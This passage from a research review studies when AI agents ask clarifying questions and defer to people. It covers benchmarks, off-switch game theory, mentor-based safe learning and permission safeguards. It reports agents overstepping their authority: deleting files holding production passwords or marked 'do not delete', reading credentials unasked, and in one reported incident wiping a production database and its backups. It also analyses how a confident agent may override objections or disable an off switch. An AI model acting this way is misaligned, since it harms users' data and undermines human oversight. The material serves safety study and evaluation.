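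Some small models asked for help more often than large ones. InternVL3-1B made 0.7 requests per picture and got 27% right, while the larger InternVL3-8B made 0.3 and got 13% right. De Min and colleagues attribute such differences to the small models choosing "I do not know" less often, not to a better understanding of what was missing. When given hints, such as that rotating the object might help, the models made more requests but their accuracy barely improved. These requests look largely indiscriminate. The main results can't show this, because De Min and colleagues had removed the pictures that models could often identify at first sight. Asking for help was nearly always appropriate for the remaining pictures, so a model that asked regardless of what it saw could appear perceptive.

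Search agents can also put off asking the user by searching again. Tao and colleagues describe this as a dominant failure on DiscoBench and report that repeated searching often did worse than guessing straight away. If a description fits three films, another search is likely to return the same three, because nothing on the web shows which one the user had in mind. Repeated searching may do worse than guessing because the useless results distract the agent. Alternatively, agents may search longest on the questions they find hardest, in which case the searching doesn't cause the worse results.

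More reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. It persisted when Tao and colleagues ran the models at their highest available reasoning setting, and the small models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked less as their reasoning effort rose.

### Questions that were not needed

To tell whether a question was needed, an experimenter has to know what would have happened without it. Pu and colleagues took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks, removed one or two details from each, and had agents attempt each altered task several times without asking questions. They called a missing detail critical if every attempt failed and benign if every attempt succeeded. Of the 285 tasks in the final set, 121 are missing a critical detail, 70 are missing a benign one, and the rest had mixed results.

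GPT-5.2 asked the simulated user at least one question in 97% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and in 81% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 63% and 12%. A language model reviewed the attempts that included questions and flagged over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's, compared with 8% to 22% for the other four models. Asking questions did not lower the score, so the agents had no scoring incentive to ask fewer.

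Whether GPT-5.2 asked a question depended only weakly on whether it needed the answer. In a comparison of prompts on simulated office work, it asked in 74% of attempts with a critical gap and 58% of those with a benign one. With a prompt that made it write a plan first, it asked more often about benign gaps (88%) than about critical ones (77%). The comparison included only 15 benign tasks, so this reversal may be due to chance.

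The consequences depend on how many real requests have critical gaps. Suppose that 16% do, the share of ambiguous requests in the financial dataset that CIGAsk used, and that the rest prompt questions as often as the benign tasks did. Then, with GPT-5.2's ordinary prompt, about four in five requests that led to a question would not have needed one.

Even so, GPT-5.2 may not have asked too much. On SWE-Bench Pro, its pass rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was easier on the user, asking in only 11% of attempts, but its pass rate stayed at 79%. On the tasks with critical gaps, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 71% and Sonnet from 45% to 48%.

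On MCP-Atlas, both models gained 32 points from asking, but Sonnet needed about six questions for each additional task completed and GPT-5.2 about fourteen. Whether one more completed task justifies fourteen interruptions depends on the task and the user. These figures are averages, so a model's last few questions may have contributed much less than its first.

### What each missing fact is worth

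An agent can ask a reasonable number of questions and still ask about the wrong things. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some records, while an operator knows current facts that are missing from the records. Because each task is a mathematical optimization problem, a solver can calculate how much each missing fact matters to the plan.

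The calculation starts from a plan's loss, which is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. The value of a fact h, when the agent already knows a set S of the other hidden facts, is

Δ(h, S) = minₓ max{ ℓ(x, S), ℓ(x, S + h) }

where ℓ(x, S) is the loss of plan x if only the facts in S hold, and ℓ(x, S + h) is its loss if h holds as well. An agent that does not know whether h holds can choose the plan whose worse outcome is least bad, and Δ is the loss it still risks. If one plan is best in both cases, Δ is zero and there is no point in asking. Unlike the value of information, this measure doesn't use probabilities, so an unlikely fact counts as much as a likely one.

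In one task, the agent has to plan shared rides for two vehicles while keeping the total distance as short as possible. The table gives the value of each of four hidden facts, first to an agent that has only the records and then to one that knows all the other hidden facts.

| Hidden fact | Value with only the records | Value once the other facts are known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
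| No passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must return by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |
| Peter has a companion | 0 | 0 |

An agent with only the records can plan for vehicle 1 to be back by 10:00 in case the deadline applies, but if it doesn't, the route will be 35% longer than necessary. Once the agent knows the other facts, the deadline changes the route's length by less than 1%.

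The ride limit has the opposite pattern. Based on the records alone, at least one shortest plan already keeps every ride within 25 minutes, so the limit changes nothing. When the other facts also hold, no shortest plan does, and keeping to the limit makes the route 14% longer. An agent with one-step lookahead would therefore see no reason to ask about the limit first. The two answers in the branch example were also worth nothing separately, but they were reports of the same fact, whereas the ride limit matters only when other facts hold.

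Vehicle 2's deadline is a control. It has the same form as vehicle 1's deadline and sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same with or without it. The 43 tasks contain 95 such controls. A fact can be useless to the planner even if it greatly affects the result. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

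Tang and colleagues told the agents that their first plan would be carried out and scored, and that they should therefore ask questions before planning. The operator could send up to 15 messages, and questions carried no penalty. In the main experiment, a language model played the operator and answered only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. The next table shows what each agent had learned before its first plan and how good that plan was.

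| Model | Questions per task | Facts that mattered | Controls | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned the facts that mattered only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the control facts. The operator volunteered some of these facts, but the result is much the same if we count only those the agents asked about. The difference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the control facts.

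Missing information caused far more failures than poor planning. Depending on the model, the agents' first plan was impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start.

The comparison with the controls probably makes the agents look less discerning than they were. A control is worthless because of its content, which the agent cannot know until it asks. For example, Vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, and the best plan already meets that deadline. A 9:40 deadline might have changed the whole plan, so asking about it was reasonable. Even an ideal agent would learn some controls. It could still do better than these four, because every agent had a solver and could have tried several return times for each vehicle to see which ones changed the route. Each task was also run only once, and the margins of error for the two kinds of fact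 overlap.

An agent's later plans are a poor measure of how well it asked questions. After up to two rejections, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62, because an agent can learn from a rejection that something is wrong and sometimes what it is.

### Getting an answer and misusing it

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents understood as well as what they built, in order to separate getting an answer from using it. Its 100 tasks come from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. In a separate run from the same conversation, it answers questions about the client's requirements. Agents are told to clarify important details and can ask any number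 of questions.

Li and colleagues ran two of the nine models under three conditions. A task passes only if the software passes every test.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: understanding score | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: understanding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6% | 41% | 5% | 35% |
| Questions allowed | 49% | 72% | 39% | 73% |
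| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 93% | 71% | 96% |

Asking questions greatly improved both models' results. GPT-5.6 Luna still scored 26 points lower than it did with the full requirements, and even with those it failed a quarter of the tasks.

Most of the missing 26 points probably come from questions that the agent never asked. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on which of the nine models was asking. The agents chose when to stop, and they stopped too early even though Li and colleagues had told them to ask questions and they had no reason to limit the number. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would ask without that instruction.

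Misunderstanding was less common. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases and incompletely in another 2% to 15%. They also sometimes understood a requirement but failed to implement it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that badly formed data should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce an empty result. But its program first converted its input into a list. This turned one kind of badly formed data into a valid empty history, so no error appeared.

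For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the description was correct but the code failed. A task has about five requirements, and the code has to meet them all. If each requirement independently had a 7% chance of failing in this way, about 30% of tasks would fail.

Pu and colleagues found that misread answers were more common. Their language-model reviewer flagged them in 30% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included questions, 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. These figures count whole attempts, which may contain several answers, so they can't be compared directly with rates per requirement. The models are also older than those in SWE-Clar.

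### When in a task to ask

Results from two of these benchmarks seem to conflict on whether an agent should ask early. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written description of each database task, without access to the database or its documentation. The model asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore both. The difference was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the description. An agent that asked all its questions on first reading the request would miss most of what it needed to know.

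Li and colleagues found that asking before coding worked much better than asking throughout. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26% of the SWE-Clar tasks when it could switch between questions and coding, compared with 49% when it had to finish asking first. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Both models also understood the requirements less well at the end when they could switch, even though they had more chances to ask. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with the client's latest answers. Agents may also ask too little at the start because they know they can ask later.

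The two results are compatible, because the SWE-Clar agents could inspect the project files before and between their questions. Together, the results suggest that an agent should look around first, ask about what it finds, and only then start to build. The SWE-Clar comparison covers only two inexpensive models, and the client's requirements stayed fixed. Early questions would be less useful if the requirements changed.

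In the Upwork conversations between freelancers and clients, requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the conversation 69% of the time, on average. A freelancer who stopped listening at that point would have missed about three in ten. The messages do not show when the freelancers began to write code.

### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of these results come from conversations with simulated users. Tang and colleagues checked how much this matters by having 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. They compared the people's replies with those of a language model that had the same facts and a simple prompt.

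The people wrote shorter replies than the language model did, and their replies were much less helpful when the agent got something wrong. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. The language model left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. An agent tested with the language model therefore gets many corrections without having to ask for them.

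The simulated operator made the agent's plans look worse before feedback than they did with people, and slightly better after it. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 49% of sessions with the simulated operator and 33% with people. By the final plan, the figures were 6% and 8%.

Tang and colleagues then built a second simulator that copies how often people accept, reject, hint and correct. This simulator played the operator in the main results above, and it withheld the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. When they ran the same agent on 24 tasks with each simulator, the first plan was impossible in 16 cases with the new one and 14 with the old one. With both simulators, the first plan failed far more often than when the agent had all the facts, so the main finding doesn't depend on which simulator was used.

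The participants were not professional dispatchers. They worked from written notes, could see whether a plan was wrong, and had instructions to answer only questions about specific objects. The last rule prevents an agent from getting every fact with one broad question, but it also makes the operator less forthcoming than many real colleagues. If asked whether anything was unusual about today, a real dispatcher would probably mention that a driver had to be back by 10:00. HiL-Bench has a similar rule, so an agent that tends to ask broad questions might do better with real colleagues than it does in either test.

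Simulated users also make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second language model checked the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them and sent back 561 out of 4,418 for revision. About 300 of those first drafts were wrong (7% of all replies), and 42 were still wrong after revision. Without such a check, agents may lose points for some of the simulated user's errors. With it, the simulated client may be more reliable than a real client.

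None of these tests measures how often agents ask questions in ordinary use. Coding products such as Claude Code include a tool for questioning the user. Trinh and colleagues write that agents rarely use such features at the right time, but they support this with a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, not with usage records. Benchmark rates are a poor substitute for those records because the designers deliberately put gaps in the tasks, and nobody has shown that everyday requests contain as many.

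## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that values information properly should need to be surer before acting when a mistake would do more harm. How often it should ask is harder to predict, because one unreliable answer can be worthless when the possible loss is very large, as in the branch example. The clearest test is therefore whether the agent goes ahead less often when the instruction indicates that a mistake would do more damage.

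### Whether agents hold back when more is at stake

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark that allows this test. UnderSpecBench has 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family comes with 32 versions of the instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The software environment and the correct action stay the same, while the wording varies in three ways:

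- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague request with hints that the system is in live use.
- The target has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Severity has two levels. The action affects either a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake would spread to other people and nobody could undo it.

After each run, a program checked whether the agent had changed the right object, a wrong one, or more than the task required. Ji and colleagues switched off per-action confirmation, so no person could stop a command before it ran.

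They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its commands. The agents acted in 48% to 83% of runs, and when they acted, they crossed a boundary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. The table shows how the pooled results changed between the lowest and highest levels of each variable.

| What changed in the instruction | Runs in which the agent acted | Of those, fully correct | Of those, wrong object |
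|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, from clear to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
| Target, from named to ambiguous | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Severity, from contained to shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

Signs of wider damage reduced the readiness to act by only 1.5 points. The drop was between three and five points in three of the five combinations, one showed no change, and in one the agent acted slightly more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked a question in 47% of the high-severity runs and 42% of the others. The effect is in the predicted direction, but it is small for a change from a contained system to one where mistakes are permanent.

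The comparison is a somewhat imperfect test of the theory because it pools clear instructions with ambiguous ones, and even a careful agent should carry out a clear instruction on a production system. A test limited to ambiguous targets would test the theory better. Ji and colleagues also point out that severity has only two levels, which makes it a weaker manipulation than the other two.

For the most ambiguous targets, the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs and were fully correct in 8.6% of the runs where they acted. At that success rate, acting is better than doing nothing only if a mistake does less than a tenth as much harm as a correct action does good.

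The agents may have ignored the harm, or they may have been so sure of their guess that the harm seemed irrelevant. An agent that is 99% confident should act even when a mistake is 90 times as bad as a success is good. The benchmark did not record the agents' confidence, so its results can't distinguish these explanations, which need different remedies.

The agents asked more often as the target became more ambiguous. Ji and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous target gives the agent a specific question to ask, whereas a severe consequence tells it that the action is dangerous but not what information is missing. Codex-5.1-mini also asked more often in OpenAI's Codex harness (32% of runs) than in the open-source OpenCode harness (10.5%). Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier, but they did not test this.

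By the paper's definitions, the shares of safe runs, boundary-crossing runs and runs with no effect should add up to 100%, but the published figures total between 115% and 121%. The action rates above agree with the first two shares, so the error is probably in the third. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and much stronger ones have come out since.

### Telling the agent what it may do

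If agents do not work out the limits of their authority, a user can write them down. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user does not. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four coding products they tested deleted the settings file.

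Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a "Scope of consent" block. The block stated what the user had authorized but did not tell the agent to ask for permission. Removing it raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

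The effect was much smaller in their main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the prompt's style, the files and other details. There, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no limits and 11.8% of those that stated them explicitly, a difference that could be due to chance. The smaller set's results were also unstable. MiniMax's rate without the block fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when the set was generated again with a different random seed. Stating the limits probably helps, but how much is unclear.

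The choice of harness made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, and agents in OpenHands completed slightly more of their tasks. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenHands asking the user before it continues, but that explanation is doubtful because they had turned off interactive confirmation in every product. Something else about OpenHands, such as its standing instructions, may have made the model more restrained. Some of the reported oversteps are also debatable, as human annotators agreed with 19 of the 25 they checked.

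An agent can violate written limits. In one OpenHands run, GLM-4.6 treated a whole folder as temporary leftovers and deleted a file marked "do not delete", along with a database script that the company had to keep for legal compliance.

An agent can overstep its authority just by looking for information. Qu and colleagues count reading a sensitive file without authorization as a violation, even if the agent changes nothing. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), varies whether the prompt grants permission, denies it or doesn't mention it. In one run where the prompt didn't mention permission, Claude Code opened a file of credentials and copied the address of the production database into the script it was writing. A robot can listen at a door without doing harm, but an agent that searches a company's files to avoid bothering the user may see things it has no right to see, so asking the user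 is a safer way to learn the same fact.

### Why uncertainty gives an agent reason to defer

The agents in these tests acted when they should have stopped. A theoretical argument suggests that an agent with the right kind of goal would have an incentive to let a person stop it. The argument starts from the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an agent act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions, and θ, a description of what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the agent starts with a prior over it and learns more from what the person does.

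*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to one decision. The agent is considering an action worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It can act without consulting the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Deferring is then the best choice if four premises hold:

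1. The agent's goal is to do what is good for the person, not to complete a fixed task.
2. It is uncertain whether the action is good for them.
3. The person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.
4. Waiting costs nothing.

If the agent acts at once, it expects E[U], and if it switches itself off it gets 0. Without the person it can therefore expect max(E[U], 0). If it waits, the person stops every harmful action and allows every good one, so the result is max(U, 0) whatever U turns out to be, and the agent expects E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than either of theirs:

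E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is an instance of the theorem that free information cannot hurt an ideal reasoner, where the information is the person's decision.

Suppose an agent told to free up disk space wants to delete a folder of old test results. There is an 80% chance that deleting it is worth 1 to the user and a 20% chance that the user still needs the results, in which case deleting them loses 10. Deleting at once has an expected value of −1.2, so without the user's help the agent should leave the folder alone, which has a value of 0. Waiting for the user's decision has an expected value of 0.8. If the results were easy to reproduce and losing them meant a loss of only 1, deleting at once would be worth 0.6 and waiting would still be worth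 0.8. Compared with the agent's best choice on its own, waiting therefore gains 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the reason to wait is stronger when a mistake would do more harm.

The argument depends mostly on the first and third premises. An agent whose goal is to free up disk space gains nothing from the user's veto, which can only prevent it from doing so. If the user's decision had nothing to do with U, as when lightning cuts the power, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off.

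The fourth premise is rarely true. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Freedman and Gleave that the main results require free feedback. If the interruption subtracts 0.3 from the payoff, the agent in the example should still wait when the possible loss is 10 but not when it is 1. This seems reasonable, but it means the theory supports deferring only when the possible loss is large enough to justify the interruption.

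### When the person makes mistakes

People make mistakes both when they approve actions and when they refuse them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly reliable at choosing what to do and the toddler is not, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In their model, an imperfect person errs mostly when little is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the person would wrongly refuse an action worth 1 about 27% of the time, but would allow one worth −10 less than once in 20,000 times. In the disk-space example, waiting for this person is worth about 0.58 when the possible loss is 10, so the agent should still wait. When the possible loss is 1, waiting is worth 0.53 and deleting at once is worth 0.6, so the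 agent should delete without waiting.

For a bell-curve belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules what the agent would have done alone. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choice tracks U. The second term is what the agent would lose if the person intervened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice always depends on only five summary statistics.

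An agent can allow for a person's mistakes and still have reason to defer, as robots did when they modelled how accurate and available their helpers were. But how well this works depends on how accurately the agent models those mistakes. If people err because they are tired or in a hurry, and not because the choice is unimportant, they will also fail to stop some disastrous actions.

### When the person does not know what the agent knows

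The off-switch result also assumes that the person has all the information needed to judge the action. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

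| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because running it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which could crash the computer. A perfectly cooperative agent should therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

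This particular problem goes away if the agent says which version its code is for. The user can then allow exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. They also show that partial remedies are less dependable, by constructing cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the best policy defer less often.

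When a coding agent asks for approval, it should include whatever it has found out. "May I delete this folder?" is a much worse request than "May I delete this folder? Two scripts opened files in it yesterday."

Sometimes the user is missing more than one fact. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to retry payments that time out. The request logs show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Not knowing this, the user would say yes if the agent asked "Shall I add the retry?" Liu and colleagues also analysed 100 real coding conversations and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

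They also built a benchmark in which the user is unaware of some requirements but the agent can discover all of them from the project. Eight leading models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower on it than when they received the full requirements. Telling a model to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needs, rather than as the complete specification, recovered 16 to 34 points. Deferring to the user can't recover the rest, because the user doesn't know the missing requirements.

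### When the agent is sure and wrong

Every version of the argument depends on the agent being uncertain, but an agent can become certain and still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the disk-space example is convinced that deleting the folder is worth 1. It still expects the user to refuse by mistake 27% of the time, so it values waiting at 0.73 and deleting immediately at 1. If the user has already objected, the agent treats the objection as one of those mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent with no doubt about what a person wants should defer only if that person never makes mistakes.

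More evidence does not help if the truth is missing from the agent's list of possibilities. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero however often the user objects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this kind of error for future work.

One reply is for the agent to reserve some probability for reasons it has not thought of. If the agent allows a 5% chance that deleting the folder would lose 10 for some unknown reason, deleting at once is worth 0.45 and waiting is worth 0.69, so it waits. A reserve of just under 3% would be enough here. But nobody can calculate the right reserve for unlisted reasons, and one that is too large makes the agent useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened their incentive to wait but reduced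 the value of what they did.

An agent also has less reason to defer as it learns. If it expects an action to be worth 1 with a standard deviation of 2, deferring to a rational person adds 0.40. With a standard deviation of 1 it adds 0.08, and with 0.5 it adds only 0.004. By then, even a slight delay or a small chance of human error would make the agent go ahead without waiting.

Defenders of the argument can correctly answer that an agent with accurate beliefs about what the person wants should behave this way. The person would hardly ever overrule such an agent, so little is lost when it stops asking. But the person cannot tell from the outside whether the agent's beliefs are accurate, and the off switch matters most when they are not. The agents tested on UnderSpecBench were not designed as players of an assistance game, but they went ahead in most of the runs where they had the least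 idea which object the user meant.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A coding agent that can read the user's email has such a source.

### Learning from a mentor

An agent could also learn which actions are safe by asking someone who knows. Ordinary learning algorithms try everything and improve from their mistakes, which doesn't work if a mistake cannot be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a mentor instead in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*.

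In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation xₜ and chooses an action yₜ. The probability that the round passes without catastrophe is μ(xₜ, yₜ), and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all the rounds. If each round is 99.9% safe, the average is also 99.9%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is only 37%. By the same reasoning, Ren and colleagues' guarantee that their robot succeeds at least 85% of the time is too weak when mistakes are irreversible. At exactly 85%, a robot has only a 20% chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure.

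The agent can ask the mentor what to do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues measure its performance by its regret, the expected difference between the logarithm of the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the logarithm of the agent's. The agent observes no rewards, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Their first result is that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For example, if every situation is unlike all the previous ones and only the mentor knows which action is safe, the agent has no basis for choosing an action itself, so it risks a catastrophe each time it does not ask.

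The positive result needs two further assumptions. The first is that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The second is that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the number of rounds grows, so the agent ends up almost as safe as the mentor.

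*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that have to perform well as well as avoid disaster. The agent follows its ordinary learning algorithm if its current situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise it asks for help. Because it treats every unfamiliar situation as a possible catastrophe, it doesn't need to estimate how bad a mistake would be, as it would under the value-of-information approach.

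The guarantee depends on several conditions that are hard to meet in practice:

- The mentor has to be safe, because the agent is only promised to do nearly as well. If the mentor has a 37% chance of getting through the job without a catastrophe, so will the agent.
- The mentor has to answer whenever the agent asks.
- The agent has to know roughly how long it will operate. As *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* explains, the regret falls with the total number of rounds planned, not as the rounds go by, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters to suit that total.
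- The agent needs a measure of similarity that reflects danger.

The last condition may be the hardest for a language-model agent to meet. The severe and mild prompts in UnderSpecBench differ by a few substituted words, so they are nearly the same by most measures of textual similarity. An agent that has asked about restarting a test server might treat restarting the production server as familiar.

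The total number of questions can grow even as the rate of asking falls. If an agent asked 100 questions in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, the rate would drop from 1% to 0.1%, but the mentor would answer ten times as many questions.

Some experimental evidence supports asking for help in unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which agents often learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking a supervisor for help consistently improved the agents' performance. However, an agent can restart the game after a mistake, so the results may not carry over to mistakes that cannot be undone.

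### Questions, permission rules and reversible steps

A question protects the user only if the agent recognizes that it should ask. A permission rule is a useful backup when the agent is confident but wrong, because the harness stops the agent before certain commands and waits for approval. Ji and colleagues also suggest having the operating system intercept destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory tree, so that the limit holds even if both the model and the harness fail.

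Permission rules depend on the person who has to give permission, who may stop checking the requests. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts, and cites "approval fatigue" as a reason for offering an automatic mode, in which a classifier decides instead. This figure does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, since most of the requests may well be harmless. But if a user did approve 93% of requests without looking at them, the approvals would be unrelated to whether the action was good, like the lightning in the off-switch argument, and a harmful command would be approved 93% of the time.

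Fewer requests would help. If it takes 20 seconds to check a command properly, 100 requests a day take more than half an hour, and few people will keep that up. If the rule covers only the five commands that could do lasting damage, checking them takes less than two minutes. The UnderSpecBench results give some idea of which commands to check. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 60% of runs involving deployment and traffic control and 77% of those involving live infrastructure, compared with 14% to 38% in the other seven areas. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for those two areas. A rule based on the type of command will still miss some errors, because a command that is harmless on one object can be disastrous on another.

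The third safeguard is to make the first step reversible. Instead of deleting the folder, the agent can move it to an archive for 30 days. This reduces the harm from a mistake, so the agent has less need to ask. For the same reason, agents needed fewer questions when users could correct them.

The next table compares the safeguards in the disk-space example, assuming an 80% chance that deleting the folder is right and a loss of 10 if it is wrong. The careful user makes the correct decision 95% of the time. Restoring an archived folder is a loss of 0.5, but one mistake in ten goes unnoticed until the archive has expired, and the loss is then the full 10. The figures don't include any loss for interrupting the user.

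| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deletes the folder at once | −1.20 |
| Asks a user who approves 93% of requests unread | −1.12 |
| Leaves the folder alone | 0 |
| Archives the folder without asking | 0.51 |
| Asks a careful user, then deletes | 0.66 |
| Asks a careful user, then archives | 0.75 |

If the user approves nearly everything, the permission rule is hardly better than no safeguard and worse than leaving the folder alone. Archiving without asking achieves most of what a careful user's approval does, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. A careful decision by the user improves the result by 0.66 if the agent can only delete, but by only about 0.24 if it can archive. The user can then save their attention for actions that have no reversible version.

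Archiving works only if someone notices the mistake in time. If half the mistakes went unnoticed, archiving without asking would be worth −0.25, and the agent should leave the folder alone or ask. The agent must also be unable to delete the archive. In the 2026 incident at the software company PocketOS, an agent that was reportedly working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

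Many actions have no reversible first step. An agent can't take back an email it has sent, or make a password secret again after copying it into a file that others can read. It can often prepare such an action without carrying it out, for example by saving the email as a draft, but a person still has to read the draft carefully before it is sent.
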